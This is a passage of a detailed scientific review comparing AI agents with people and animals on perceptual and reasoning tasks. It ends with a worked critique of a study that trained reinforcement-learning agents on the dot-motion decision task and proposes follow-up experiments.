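| 0.25 | 80% | 66 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 41 |
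| 1 | 99.7% | 15 |

With extrema detection, accuracy rises and response time falls as the motion gets stronger, just as they do when a subject accumulates evidence. Stine and colleagues fitted the drift diffusion model to the mean response times of a simulated subject that used extrema detection, and the model then predicted the subject's accuracy almost perfectly. The model's distributions of response times also looked like the subject's.

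Extrema detection can imitate integration because the experimenter usually doesn't know how clearly the subject sees each sample or how long the non-decision time is. Extrema detection discards most of the evidence, but sharper motion vision can make up for that. When Stine and colleagues fitted both models to people, extrema detection needed a sensitivity four to seven times as high. It also produces many very short decisions, so it needs a non-decision time that is typically 50 to 150 milliseconds longer to match real response times.

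Accuracy improves when the experimenter shows the dots for longer. This is another supposed sign of accumulation, but extrema detection also predicts it. With more time, a strong sample is more likely to appear before the dots vanish, so the subject guesses less often.

The two models are easier to tell apart with more data. Stine and colleagues simulated 200 experiments of about 1,200 trials each, and 63 of them gave no strong support to either model. With about 12,000 trials each, all but one clearly favoured the right model.

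A better design needs fewer trials. Stine and colleagues gave six people a version of the dot task that constrained both unknown quantities, sensitivity and non-decision time. In some blocks people answered when they liked, and in others the experimenter set the viewing time. The dots were the same, so a correct model should fit both kinds of block with a single value for sensitivity. In a separate set of trials, all the dots moved together and people had to answer as fast as possible. Those decisions took almost no time, so the response times gave a direct estimate of non-decision time.

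With these constraints, extrema detection failed at least one test for every person. The case for perfect accumulation was strong for three people and mixed for the other three. Extrema detection predicted the choices of two of those three better, but accumulation fitted the full distributions of response times better for all six. Leaky accumulation, in which older evidence gradually fades, is a middle ground. Stine and colleagues concluded that five of the six people added up evidence over a prolonged period.

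Hyafil, de la Rocha and colleagues (2023) replied with a more direct test in *Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions*. They used experiments in which the stimulus was a series of separate pulses whose strengths the experimenter had set. For example, if seven pulses have strengths of +2, +2, −3, +2, +1, 0 and 0, where plus means rightward, the total is +4 and a subject that adds them up should answer "right". A subject that waits for an extreme pulse should tend to answer "left", because the strongest single pulse points that way.

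This kind of conflict occurred in 2.6% of one monkey's trials and 5.5% of the other's, more than 1,800 trials for each animal. Both monkeys followed the total more often than the strongest pulse. Accumulation also described the behaviour of the people and rats in the other datasets better than competing models did. This is good evidence that mammals often accumulate. However, in the tasks analysed, the experimenter decided when the stimulus ended, and subjects that choose when to respond might behave differently.

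The same test suits agents well because the experimenter knows every frame an agent has received and can build as many conflicting trials as needed. An agent that picks an answer from a list also has no movement delay, which removes one of the two unknowns behind the imitation.

### The same score with different behaviour

Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans From Machines*, looked at how often people and agents with equal scores behave differently. They gave 30 browser tasks to 97 people and to agents built on three vision-language models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model did the whole set 50 times. The tasks included classics such as mental rotation and the Stroop task, and each lasted at most a minute or ten trials.

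On 13 tasks, the scores of people and agents did not differ significantly. The researchers then trained a classifier for each task to tell people from agents using features of their behaviour, such as how often a subject in a memory task swapped two items in a sequence. In a task that asked for all the pictures of a certain object, people and agents scored equally well but clicked on the pictures in different orders.

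Rmus and colleagues report the classifiers' success as an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen human run as more likely to be human than a randomly chosen agent run. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| | Behavioural features | Scores alone |
|---|---|---|
| 13 tasks with matched scores | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 17 tasks with different scores | 0.87 | 0.80 |

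The contrast in the first row results partly from how the tasks were chosen. Rmus and colleagues picked those 13 tasks because the groups' scores were similar, so the scores could hardly have separated the groups. The second row is a fairer test of whether behaviour is generally more revealing than scores, and behaviour's advantage there is much smaller. The classifiers also used several behavioural features but only one score.

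An AUC of 0.88 on tasks with matched scores is clear evidence that equal scores do not imply equal behaviour. It is weaker evidence about people and machines in general, because the 150 agent runs came from only three models, all released in 2025, and the classifier may have learned traits specific to those three. Some features may also reflect the interface, since the agents gave coordinates and a program did the clicking.

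Three of the four authors work for Proof of Human, a company with a commercial interest in telling people from machines. Their affiliation makes an independent replication desirable, though it doesn't justify rejecting the numbers.

The agents also saw snapshots of the screen instead of continuous video. Many of the tasks on which they did worse than people involved movement, such as judging which way a walking figure was heading, and Rmus and colleagues attribute the worse performance on these tasks to the snapshots. These agents would have the same disadvantage in the dot task, unlike a deep RL agent that receives every frame.

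In a second experiment, the researchers removed some of the differences by training language models to match the human averages on chosen behavioural features in three tasks. A classifier then labelled 66% of these models' runs as human, compared with at most 20% for the original agents. But the figure fell to 39% when the classifier used features left out of the training, and to 20% when the models did a different task from the one they had trained on. Researchers who build an agent to reproduce a pattern therefore need to test it on patterns they didn't use to build it.

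### Closed shapes and short loose ends

A network can reach a high score without using the process the task seems to require. Funke and colleagues studied this with images of a shape made of three to nine straight lines. Half of the images showed a closed shape and the other half showed a shape with a gap, with a few shorter lines around it as distractors. Psychologists think people solve such problems by contour integration, or linking the pieces of a line into a whole.

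People picked out the image with the closed shape 88% of the time. ResNet-50, a photo-classification network that the researchers had trained further on these images, was right 99.95% of the time. This higher accuracy does not by itself show that the network had learned what a closed shape is.

The researchers then changed the images without retraining the network. It still did well when the shapes had more sides or moderately sized curves, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when they altered the colour or thickness of the lines. People still scored 91% when the lines were white instead of black. Funke and colleagues did not test people on most of the other changes, but it seems very unlikely that a slightly thicker line would have caused them similar difficulty.

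They also trained BagNet-33, which works from small patches of an image and can't relate distant parts of a line to each other. It still scored close to 90%, about the same as the people. Judged by score alone, it matched human vision better than the other network did, even though it couldn't follow the whole outline.

BagNet-33 had relied on a shortcut that the researchers had not noticed when they designed the images. The distractors' lines were all fairly long, so a short line with a loose end had to belong to a shape with a gap. ResNet-50 doesn't seem to have relied on this clue, because it still did well when the distractors included short lines, whereas BagNet-33 failed. How ResNet-50 solved the task remains unknown.

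A mechanism is sufficient for a task if it can produce good performance, and necessary if nothing else can. BagNet-33 shows that contour integration was not necessary for these images, but it does not show that people do without contour integration. An agent that accumulates evidence and does well on the dot task shows that accumulation is sufficient. To test whether an agent of that design needs its memory, the experimenter can remove the recurrent layer, retrain the agent and see whether it still does well.

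### The same errors for different reasons

Even matching mistakes can have different causes. Funke and colleagues mention the rotating snakes illusion, a still picture that seems to move. Other researchers found that a neural network also responded to the picture as if it were moving. In people the illusion depends on small eye movements or blinks, which the network lacked, so its error must have had a different cause.

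In *Exploring strategy differences between humans and monkeys with recurrent neural networks*, Tsuda, Richmond and Sejnowski (2023) found a subtler case while trying to explain a difference between humans and monkeys. In a memory task designed by John Wittig's group, the subject sees a series of pictures and reports whether the last is the same as the first. For example, the right answer is "yes" for A-B-C-A and "no" for B-A-C-A.

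People and monkeys both did well, but their mistakes differed. People wrongly said "yes" about equally often whether the last picture had also appeared second or third, but monkeys did so more often when it had appeared second. Wittig's group concluded that people checked the first picture specifically, while monkeys used a "recency" strategy, judging by when they had last seen the picture.

Tsuda and colleagues used reward to train recurrent networks on the same task. The networks received each picture as a number instead of an image. Before training, they answered randomly. After 20,000 trials their errors resembled the monkeys', and after 50,000 they resembled the people's. The two species might therefore be at different stages of the same learning process rather than have different kinds of memory.

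This explanation needs care. If monkeys are at an earlier stage of learning than people, it can't be for lack of trials, because they usually have far more practice on a laboratory task. They may instead understand less of the task at the outset, since nobody can tell them the rule. The networks also didn't go through the monkey-like stage in every version of the task, although Tsuda and colleagues found that some of these exceptions came from measuring too few trials or too few moments in training.

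The researchers then looked inside the half-trained networks and found that they were not using recency at all. A subject that judged only by how recently the last picture had appeared would make the same number of errors whichever picture came first. When picture 1 appeared second and last, each of the other four pictures in first place should therefore account for 25% of the errors, but in the networks picture 2 accounted for 68% and picture 5 for only 0.3%. The networks had similar representations of sequences whose first pictures had similar numbers, and with little training they confused these sequences. This confusion happened to produce more of the kind of errors that the monkeys made.

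When Tsuda and colleagues recoded the pictures so that all were equally similar to each other, ten networks averaged about 25% for each picture, which looked like a recency strategy. But every network they examined individually was still very uneven in its own way, and none was using that strategy.

Monkeys may still rely on recency, but researchers now have a new prediction to test, that each monkey's errors should depend on which picture came first. An agent may be most useful as a model of an animal when it reproduces a known pattern of behaviour for an unexpected reason, because this can suggest an experiment that nobody had thought necessary.

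### When a subject fails

A subject may fail a test because the test prevents it from showing an ability it has. Firestone describes this as a gap between competence and performance. Researchers can check for it by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again.

Sometimes a failure remains even after the most obvious obstacle is removed. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but this could be because their vocal tracts can't produce the sounds. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky with people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Firestone argues that this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

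Junkyung Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge simple relations between shapes. The networks easily learned to tell whether one shape was inside another, but stayed at or near chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. On one such same-or-different problem, people need about six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million.

Firestone rejected several superficial explanations for the difference between people and the networks. Giving the networks human limitations would not help, because people did better. People and networks chose between the same two answers. The images did not seem to favour people either, since even ducklings and insects can do similar tasks. He concluded that the difference was probably deep, at least for networks of these designs.

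Kim and colleagues suggested that their networks, which had at most six layers, failed because they lacked feedback, in which later stages of processing influence earlier ones. Funke and colleagues disagreed. They tested ResNet-50, which has many more layers but no feedback, and which had already learned to classify photographs. It reached high accuracy on all the same-different problems with 28,000 examples.

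Feedback is therefore not necessary for these problems. Firestone knew of an early version of this result and called the method inefficient. 28,000 examples is far more than six, but people who learn from six already have a lifetime of visual experience. Funke and colleagues found that ResNet-50 also had more trouble with same-different problems than with spatial ones when it had only 1,000 examples, and they point out that a human visual system with no previous experience might too. It is still unclear whether people learn such relations more efficiently. Firestone's checks were sensible, but they covered differences in the test, not differences in size and experience between the networks and the people.

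### Too generous or too strict

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about when to credit an animal with a human ability. Voudouris and colleagues think AI researchers should learn from both sides.

Researchers should be cautious about inferring human-like abilities from human-like behaviour. Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues that his owner gave unconsciously. People also often infer too much from behaviour. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described vehicles that follow a few fixed rules, yet seem to an observer to act out of fear, aggression or love. A more practical reason for caution is that some image classifiers rival people in accuracy but fail after tiny changes to a picture.

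The opposite mistake is to deny an ability because the subject doesn't show it in a human way. The primatologist Frans de Waal called this "anthropodenial", as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Language models, for example, used to do badly at sums with large numbers, partly because they received text in chunks, so "100" could be a single symbol rather than three digits. When researchers reduced this problem, the models did much better.

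Critics of AI can also hold it to a standard that people don't meet. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this "anthropofabulation", which means scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence. For example, Ying and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine AI tests of common sense and social reasoning. On average, people agreed with the official answers only 70% of the time, so a model with a perfect score would not be behaving like a person.

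According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), psychologists use the distinction between performance and competence to explain away both success and failure in people, but researchers who study language models use it almost entirely to explain away success.

Both sides can defend a preferred conclusion indefinitely, because they can always propose another possible trick to explain a success or another possible obstacle to explain a failure. A fair rule is to require both to specify their explanation and test it. Someone who suspects a trick should say what it is and design trials on which it would fail, as Hyafil and colleagues did for extrema detection. Someone who suspects a hidden ability should name the obstacle and show that performance improves without it, as Lepori and Firestone did when they replaced transcription with easier questions.

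People and AI models can get similar scores while relying on different rules. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave both 480 puzzles in which coloured grids change according to a hidden rule, and asked them to produce the next grid and explain the rule. OpenAI's o3 model, which received the grids as numbers, solved 76%, while people, who saw pictures, solved 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct grids were based on a wrong rule or one the designers had not intended, such as a pattern in the numbers that stood for the colours, compared with about 7% of people's.

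When o3 received pictures instead, it solved only 29% of the puzzles but described the intended rule for 40%. Its score therefore understated its grasp of the rules with pictures, after overstating it in the other format. The human figure is less certain because about a fifth of people's explanations for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify.

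## A worked assessment of one study of dot-motion decisions

Wispinski and colleagues trained agents on the dot task to test a theory that primates accumulate evidence because they have to earn rewards in a noisy world that changes over time. They also gave 13 people a version of the task and compared the agents with these people and with published data from monkeys.

| | Monkeys | People | Agents |
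|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Dots in a 5-degree patch on a monitor | Dots in a 5-degree patch on a monitor | Seven dots in a 55-by-55-pixel image |
| Response | Eye movement to a target | Reach to touch a target on the screen | Choice of "left", "right" or "wait", or movement of a simulated arm |
| Source of the rule | Reward | Instructions | Reward |
| Practice | Many daily sessions | 400 trials in all, 10 of them practice | About 2.5 million steps |
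| Feedback | A drink after a correct answer | None | Reward after each answer during training |
| Incentive | Drinks | Course credit | 1 for a correct answer, multiplied by 0.99 for each step of delay |
| Unit of time | Milliseconds | Milliseconds | Steps, at 60 or 180 per simulated second |
| Number of subjects | 2 | 13 | 10 for each main version |

The monkey column describes the experiment by Hanks and colleagues, who analysed 16,412 trials from two monkeys. Wispinski and colleagues reproduce one monkey's curves from that experiment. They take their monkey data on changes of mind from *Decoding and perturbing decision states in real time* (Peixoto, Verhein and colleagues, 2021) and their graphs of average activity in monkey neurons from a 2007 review. They compare agents with monkeys by placing graphs side by side, without measuring how similar the graphs are.

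Wispinski's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Adaptive decision making in dynamic environments by artificial and biological agents*, describes an earlier version of the study, with the same main results and some important details that the 2026 paper leaves out.

The displays for people and agents were more alike than they appear in the table. The density of the human display corresponds to about 5.5 dots per frame, close to the agents' seven. A coherent dot would take 1 second to cross the human patch and about 0.9 seconds to cross the agents' image.

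Practice and feedback differed much more. At 60 steps per second, 2.5 million steps of training last nearly 12 hours and contain at least 13,000 trials. The people did 400 trials and got no feedback, because the researchers wanted to ask how confident people were. They therefore had no way to discover whether they were looking at the dots for too long or too short a time.

### How the agent works

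At each step, the agent receives the four most recent frames. The test displays cycle through three sets of dots, showing one set per frame, so a coherent dot reappears three frames later and three pixels further along. Four frames are therefore just enough to show one movement of one set.

A convolutional layer applies 64 filters, each covering 5 by 5 pixels in all four frames. The network then adds up each filter's output over the whole image. This leaves 64 numbers, which can represent how much leftward or rightward motion there is but not where it is.

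These numbers enter a recurrent layer of 128 LSTM (long short-term memory) units, together with the signals about the task, the agent's last action and its last reward. Each unit stores a value c, which it updates at every step:

new c = f × old c + i × g

Here g is the new input, and f and i are gates between 0 and 1 that the network controls. If f and i both stay at 1, the unit adds up its inputs perfectly. If f is 0.9, only 35% of a piece of evidence is left after 10 steps, and if f is 0, nothing is left from earlier steps. The researchers reset the units at the start of each trial, so the previous trial could not influence an agent as it can an animal.

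The network has two outputs. The actor gives the probability of each action, and the critic estimates the discounted future reward. The algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains both. It makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than the critic estimated, but it discourages large changes in their probability. The limit was 20% at the start of training, so if a successful action had a probability of 0.5, raising it above 0.6 in one update did not improve the training objective any further.

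The agents that select an answer are called saccade agents, after the rapid eye movements that monkeys use to respond. Ten of them ran at 60 steps per second, with one pass through the network for each frame of dots. Another ten ran at 180, with three passes per frame. Ten arm agents, also running at 60 steps per second, controlled the forces at a simulated shoulder and elbow.

Wispinski and colleagues built parts of a primate-like solution into this network. They had it add up motion over the whole image because the task depends on overall motion, and they chose LSTM units partly because networks in earlier studies had used them to accumulate noisy numbers. One of those studies was Song, Yang and Wang (2017), *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*. The 2026 study's advance was to train the whole process at once, from raw pixels to arm movement.

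The study's main claims have very different levels of support.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Agents are faster and more accurate when the motion is stronger, as primates are | Supported only qualitatively |
| A higher discount factor makes agents slower and more accurate | Supported |
| Agents with recurrence add up evidence | Supported only qualitatively |
| Similar behaviour can come from agents that cannot add up evidence | Supported |
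| Agents need noise in training to learn to accumulate | Open |
| Agents change their minds before they answer | Supported only qualitatively |
| Arm agents' changes of mind tend to correct errors | Open |
| The critic's estimate follows the same pattern as human confidence | Supported only qualitatively |
| Noise and reward explain why primates accumulate evidence | Open |

### Speed and accuracy

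The 60-step saccade agents averaged 93.3% correct. This average must leave out the trials at 0% coherence, where every subject can only guess. With those trials included and the seven coherences counted equally, a perfect observer would average 92.9%, yet Wispinski reports that the best agent reached 95.5%. The weakest, an arm agent, reached 81.7%.

The best-supported result concerns the discount factor. Wispinski and colleagues trained 15 saccade agents at each of four settings.

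| Discount factor | Time for a reward to lose half its value, at 60 steps per second |
|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.28 s |
| 0.98 | 0.57 s |
| 0.99 | 1.15 s |
| 1 | Never |

Agents with higher discount factors had steeper psychometric functions and took longer to respond. The fitted trend implies that responses took about 450 milliseconds longer at a discount factor of 1 than at 0.96. None of the four groups favoured left or right. The researchers trained 60 agents and varied only the discount factor, so it almost certainly caused the differences in steepness and response time.

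It is less clear that the agents found the best speed. With a discount factor of 1, waiting does not reduce the reward unless the trial reaches its 3-second limit, so an agent that maximised its reward would use almost all of that time. But the average response times are plotted on an axis that ends at 800 milliseconds. Perhaps a longer look improved accuracy too little for the agents to learn to wait.

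The monkeys' trade-off also came about differently. Hanks and colleagues made the same two animals decide faster or slower by changing when they got their drinks. In the fast condition, the drink came immediately after a correct answer. In the accurate condition, it came no earlier than 600 to 800 milliseconds after the dots appeared, and the monkeys slowed down by 176 and 159 milliseconds and made fewer errors. Each agent had a single discount factor throughout its training, so the agents resemble a group of individuals who differ in patience. Nobody has shown that one of these agents would change its speed if the rewards changed.

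The agreement between saccade agents at 60 and 180 steps per second is encouraging, but it does not isolate the effect of extra processing. The researchers used a discount factor of 0.99 per step for both, so at 180 steps per second a reward lost half its value in only 0.38 seconds. A discount factor of about 0.9967 for the faster agents would have kept the discounting per second the same.

People and arm agents both responded faster to stronger motion, but on very different time scales. The graph of human response times extends to 6 seconds and the agents' graph to 600 milliseconds, so only the direction of the effect is comparable. Part of the gap must arise because the simulation lacked the delays of seeing and moving. People may also have been more cautious, since they had no feedback and lost nothing by waiting.

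### Do the agents add up evidence?

Wispinski and colleagues calculated how well an observer could do with a single step of motion. They built two filters that matched the leftward and rightward dots exactly, took the difference between their outputs, and chose the side with more motion. This observer was right 80.3% of the time with one step, 86.2% with two and 89.1% with three. Since the saccade agents scored 93.3%, the researchers concluded that they were using several samples of motion. (Even if the 80.3% included trials at 0% coherence, leaving them out would raise it only to 85.4%.)

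One of their own controls shows that this conclusion does not follow. They replaced the recurrent layer in nine saccade agents with a non-recurrent one, so these agents could not carry evidence from one step to the next beyond the four frames in their input. The agents still scored well above 80.3%, learned the task faster than the recurrent agents, and responded similarly to changes in coherence.

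An agent without memory can score above the one-sample limit of 80.3% by waiting for an unusually clear sample, the extreme-sample strategy described by Stine and colleagues. The limit applies to an observer that answers from whichever sample it happens to get. In the earlier example with an average sample of 0.5, answering from a single sample is correct 69% of the time, while waiting for a sample beyond 2.5 raises this to 94%. A score above the limit therefore shows that an agent waited for more samples, but the agent could have judged each one separately.

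The argument that the network accumulates evidence depends on its internal activity. On average, 75% of the convolutional outputs varied with the strength of the current motion, much like neurons in the monkey's motion area MT. In the recurrent layer, 72.9% of the units changed their activity in proportion to coherence, a pattern the researchers compare with the build-up of activity in the parietal area LIP.

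The 72.9% figure is weaker evidence of accumulation than it appears. The researchers measured each recurrent unit's change between the onset of the dots and the first full step of motion. A unit that only passed on the current motion would also change by then, and would be counted as accumulating. The total also includes some units that responded the same way to leftward and rightward motion, and these units could not help the agent choose between the two directions.

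The activity over whole trials is more convincing. In an example unit from a recurrent agent, activity rose gradually before the response, and faster for stronger motion, while in an example unit from an agent without recurrence, activity jumped only on the last step. But these are selected units from representative agents, and no measurement shows how many recurrent units kept accumulating throughout a trial. Wispinski also reports that even the recurrent agent decided from a single step of motion at 100% coherence, where one step is enough.

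The agent may also differ from the monkeys. The activity of its units before a response fitted a threshold that falls over time. In Hanks and colleagues' monkeys, LIP neurons reached about the same level of activity before a response whether the decision had been fast or slow. The brain seemed to speed up decisions by adding a signal unrelated to the direction of motion, which brought activity closer to the threshold. A falling threshold and a rising extra signal can produce the same behaviour, but the activity of single units would differ.

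The strongest evidence appears only in Wispinski's thesis, in which the researchers raised or lowered the activity of single units while the dots were on the screen. Changing a convolutional output shifted the agent's choices as if the dots contained extra motion in one direction. Changing a recurrent unit made one answer more likely and faster and the other less likely and slower, as if the running total had started closer to the first answer. Stimulating areas MT and LIP in monkeys has similar effects. This test shows that the units influence the decision, whereas recordings show only that their activity varies with it.

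The stimulation results come from example units in one agent, although according to the thesis they extend to all the agents analysed. They fit the theory qualitatively, but the 2026 paper does not include them. Together with the gradual build-up of activity, they make accumulation the most likely explanation for the recurrent agents' behaviour. The study still lacks a behavioural test that an agent without memory would fail.

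### Training without noise

The nine saccade agents trained only on noiseless dots averaged almost exactly the one-sample limit of 80.3%. Wispinski and colleagues conclude that noise in the environment is critical for primate-like decisions to emerge.

The result in the thesis is less clear-cut. Two of the nine agents trained without noise developed activity that resembled accumulation, though less clearly than the agents trained with noise. Wispinski suggests that an agent's motion filters are poor early in training, so even noise-free dots produce noisy signals inside the network. An agent whose filters improve slowly may learn to average out that noise. In another chapter of the thesis, agents that searched a 3D world for food developed accumulator-like activity without any added noise. Noise in the dots may make accumulation more likely, but it does not seem necessary.

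The comparison also changed more than the noise. Agents trained only at 100% coherence never saw a difficult trial, so they had no chance to learn that some trials require more viewing time. The test displays were also unlike any they had been trained on. An experimenter could separate these effects by training agents on several levels of noise, but only one level at a time.

The researchers say the other necessary ingredient is recurrence. This is true almost by definition, because an agent needs some form of memory to add up evidence over time. It would be more informative to know whether memory increased the agents' reward. The researchers report that agents with and without recurrence both beat the one-sample limit, but they don't report a direct comparison of their rewards. If agents without recurrence earned nearly as much, primates would have little reward-based reason to accumulate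 evidence.

The theory is also about how primates acquired this ability through evolution and development. The study shows that training by reward can be enough for a network with a suitable memory to learn something like accumulation. That makes the theory plausible, but other pressures could have led to the same result in animals.

### Changes of mind

People sometimes start reaching for one target and then turn towards the other. Researchers have also found changes of mind in neural activity before any movement. Peixoto and colleagues decoded a "decision variable" from many neurons at once. This variable predicted the monkey's upcoming choice and sometimes switched from one choice to the other during a trial.

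Wispinski and colleagues did something similar with a 180-step saccade agent. They trained a simple classifier to predict the agent's choice from its recurrent layer at the moment of the response, then applied it to earlier steps. They counted a change of mind if the prediction strongly favoured the other answer for at least four steps in a row (22 milliseconds). These changes were more common on difficult trials, and more of them ended in a correct answer than in an error. The results were similar for most but not all of the cut-offs the researchers tried.

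This result adds little to the evidence for accumulation. In the drift diffusion model, noise can carry the running total towards the wrong bound before it reaches the correct one. Every such path has a mirror image that leads first towards the correct bound and then to an error. For a given coherence, each correct path is more likely than its mirror image by the same factor, the ratio of correct answers to errors. A subject that is right on 80% of trials will therefore make four corrective changes for every erroneous one. Any subject that accumulates evidence and does better than chance should show this pattern.

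Another reason the comparison with monkeys is only qualitative is that the monkeys had to wait for a cue before answering, while the agent could answer at any time. The time available for a change of mind therefore differed.

Changes of mind during a reach are more interesting because they are visible in behaviour. They were more common on difficult trials in both people and arm agents. The evidence that these changes tended to correct errors is strong for people (t(12) = 6.11, p = 0.00003) but weak for the agents (t(9) = 1.86, p = 0.048).

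Both tests are one-tailed, so they count only a difference in the predicted direction. In a two-tailed test, the agents' p-value would be about 0.10. The 95% confidence interval for their difference runs from slightly below zero to more than twice the observed value. The agents may well correct their errors during a reach, but a sample of ten agents was too small to establish this.

The arm agents also had a reason to move early that people did not. To speed up learning, the researchers gave them a small reward at every step for holding the fingertip further forward, up to 0.0015. With an expected reward of 0.9 and a discount factor of 0.99, one step of delay reduces the discounted reward by about 0.009. Near the screen, the bonus therefore offset about a sixth of that loss. An agent could gain by reaching forward first and deciding on the way, so some of its changes of direction may result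 from the bonus.

### The critic's estimate and confidence

After each decision, people rated their confidence from 0 to 100%, and rated it higher when the motion was stronger. The arm agents could not give ratings, so Wispinski and colleagues instead used the critic's output just before the fingertip touched a target. At that moment the only large reward still to come is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for an error, so the critic's estimate is close to the probability of being right. This estimate was also higher when the motion was stronger.

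The critic learned to predict reward, and easy trials bring more reward, so successful training should produce this pattern. Knowing that the network contains this information is still useful. But after training, the critic doesn't affect what the agent does, because the actor alone chooses the actions. People, by contrast, can use their confidence, for example to decide whether to check an answer.

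The existing data would allow a stricter comparison. At a single coherence, people are usually less confident when they are wrong than when they are right. Testing whether the critic's estimate is also lower on the agent's errors would show whether it reflects the evidence on that particular trial or only the difficulty set by the coherence.

### A plus sign in the methods

The paper gives conflicting values for the reward an agent received when it answered before the dots appeared or after they vanished. The value is −0.1 in a figure caption and +0.1 in the methods section. A reward of +0.1 would have encouraged the behaviour the researchers wanted to prevent.

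The +0.1 in the methods section is almost certainly wrong. Wispinski's thesis gives −0.1 in both places, and the agents' behaviour is also consistent with −0.1. A trial in the 60-step saccade task continued for five steps after the agent had answered and the dots had gone. With a reward of +0.1, an agent could have collected up to 0.5 more by answering again at each of those steps, but the agents learned not to respond outside the stimulus period.

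The code would settle the matter, and Wispinski and colleagues promise to release it with the data "upon publication". In late January 2026, the preprint's public record listed no journal and only the original version, dated 18 January.

### Three experiments to add

The most urgent experiment needs no new training. An experimenter can show a trained agent two versions of the same dot movie, one with a few early frames replaced by stronger rightward motion. The comparison should include only trials on which the agent has not answered by the time the altered frames have left its four-frame input. From then on, a saccade agent without recurrence receives the same input in both versions and must respond the same way. An agent that accumulates evidence should still be more likely to answer "right" in the altered version, or should answer "right" sooner.

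Moving the altered frames earlier or later would also show how quickly the agent forgets. The researchers could run this test on all their saccade agents, including the nine trained without noise, and count how many in each group accumulate evidence. They would then be measuring behaviour instead of interpreting selected units.

New saccade agents could then learn under the two reward schedules that Hanks and colleagues gave their monkeys, with the same discount factor in both. If the reward never comes earlier than 700 milliseconds after the dots appear, an agent at 60 steps per second gains nothing by answering before step 42, so it should become slower and more accurate, as the monkeys did. Switching a trained agent from one schedule to the other while it continues to learn would show whether a single agent can change its trade-off between speed and accuracy. Some of these agents should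 run at 180 steps per second with a discount factor of 0.9967, to separate the effect of extra processing from the effect of discounting.

To address the remaining gaps, people and new arm agents should do the same reaching experiment. Both should get feedback after every answer and earn points for correct ones, and people should practise for several thousand trials. The agents should finish their training without the bonus for reaching forward. If the true effect is as large as the one in the original ten agents, a two-tailed test with 30 new agents would have nearly a 90% chance of detecting it. First estimates that only just reach significance are often too high, so 50 agents would be safer.

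The same experiment could test confidence through behaviour. On a random half of the trials, a third target would offer a certain reward of 0.7 points, compared with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error. A subject should choose it when the chance of being right seems to be below 70%. At the same coherence, subjects should be more accurate when they turn down the certain reward than on trials without that option. A subject that had learned only to avoid weak motion would not show this difference. Song and colleagues trained networks on a task of this kind, first used with monkeys.
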